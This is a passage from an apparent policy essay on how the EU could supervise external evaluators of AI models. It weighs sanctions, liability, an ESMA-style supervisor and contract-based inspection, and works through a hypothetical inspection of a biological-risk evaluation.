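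The evaluators' own costs may matter more. Unlike large firms, a team of 25 has no staff who prepare files for inspectors. If supervisors demanded the paperwork expected of a global accountancy firm, AI evaluation might become as concentrated as the DSA audits, in firms with less experience of testing models. Kalkar and colleagues would adapt the requirements to an organisation's size, so that a small one might need written procedures and declarations of interest but no compliance department.

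Concentration also weakens sanctions. Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron reduced the five largest accountancy firms to four, and regulators have since had reason to hesitate before imposing a penalty that could destroy another. With only four evaluators for biological risk, suspending one would remove a quarter of the supply, and some providers might then qualify for the exemption for those that search for an evaluator without finding one. Smaller penalties would be more credible, such as making an evaluator repeat a test at its own expense or barring a careless lead evaluator from signing reports for a year.

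Liability could also reduce the supply of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues fear that evaluators will refuse to assess the riskiest models if a company can sue them over an honest finding that lowers its share price. They suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. A draft federal law in the US would go further by making verification organisations immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That seems too generous, because it would also protect negligent evaluators.

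### Who would inspect evaluators in the EU

Nobody currently has the power to supervise external evaluators. The AI Office supervises providers, but the Code gives it no authority over the evaluators they hire.

The AI Office has the technical knowledge for the task, but it has few staff to spare and the same conflict of interest it would face in accrediting evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would rule it out because they want a supervisor that doesn't conduct evaluations itself. National audit regulators know how to inspect files and impose sanctions, but few of their inspectors could recognise poor elicitation. A European copy of the PCAOB would face a legal obstacle, because since the 1950s the EU's courts have limited how much discretion EU institutions may delegate to outside bodies.

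The EU's supervision of credit-rating agencies is a more practical model. Since 2011, a single EU authority, the European Securities and Markets Authority, has registered, inspected and fined these agencies, and charged them fees to cover the cost. Like AI evaluators, rating agencies are few, work across borders and often depend on the companies they assess. A similar authority, or a separate unit with its own management, could supervise evaluators without also commissioning evaluations from them. Setting up either would require legislation and take several years.

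Inspections could begin sooner by contract. A provider and an evaluator can agree that the evaluator will keep its file for a set period and open it to the AI Office or to a reviewer the Office accepts. The Office could announce that it will place more trust in evaluations done under such a clause. Voluntary inspection would miss the evaluators with the most to hide, but the Office could use refusals to sign to decide where to investigate.

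While evaluation methods are still changing, inspection seems more useful than full accreditation for checking competence, because an inspector can judge the work by what good teams knew at the time. But security checks have to come first, because an evaluator that loses control of a model's weights cannot undo the damage. The best combination is therefore accreditation for security, followed by inspection of finished evaluations to check competence.

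### The hypothetical evaluator under supervision

The hypothetical evaluator could not become an equivalent of a notified body, but it could work under audit-style supervision.

| | Accreditation like a notified body's | Supervision like an auditor's |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary lead and subcontracted aerosol scientist | Not allowed: too few permanent staff | Allowed if both are independent and the lead signs the report |
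| Liability insurance | Required, and the evaluator has none | Not a condition under the EU audit regulation |
| 20% of income from the provider | No fixed limit | A review after three years above 15%; the share falls to 11% next year |
| Other services to the provider | No conflicting consultancy; it sells none | No banned services; it sells none |
| After the test | The authority monitors the organisation | Inspectors may open the file or repeat the test |
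| Result | Cannot start | Can start, subject to inspection |

Suppose an inspector picks the biological test two months after the launch. The file shows that the team set its computing budgets in advance and that the engineer who left the provider eight months before the test scored no answers. It includes the statistician's decision to stop, but not the scores behind it. On the scale proposed by Kalkar and colleagues, the inspector accepts the evaluation with corrections, and the team has two weeks to add the missing scores.

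If those scores had in fact still been rising, the evaluation would be materially deficient and the evaluator would have to pay for further tests. A complete repeat would cost about EUR 300,000, a fifth of the evaluator's savings. It could afford that once, but several such findings in a year would use up the savings that keep it independent of the provider.
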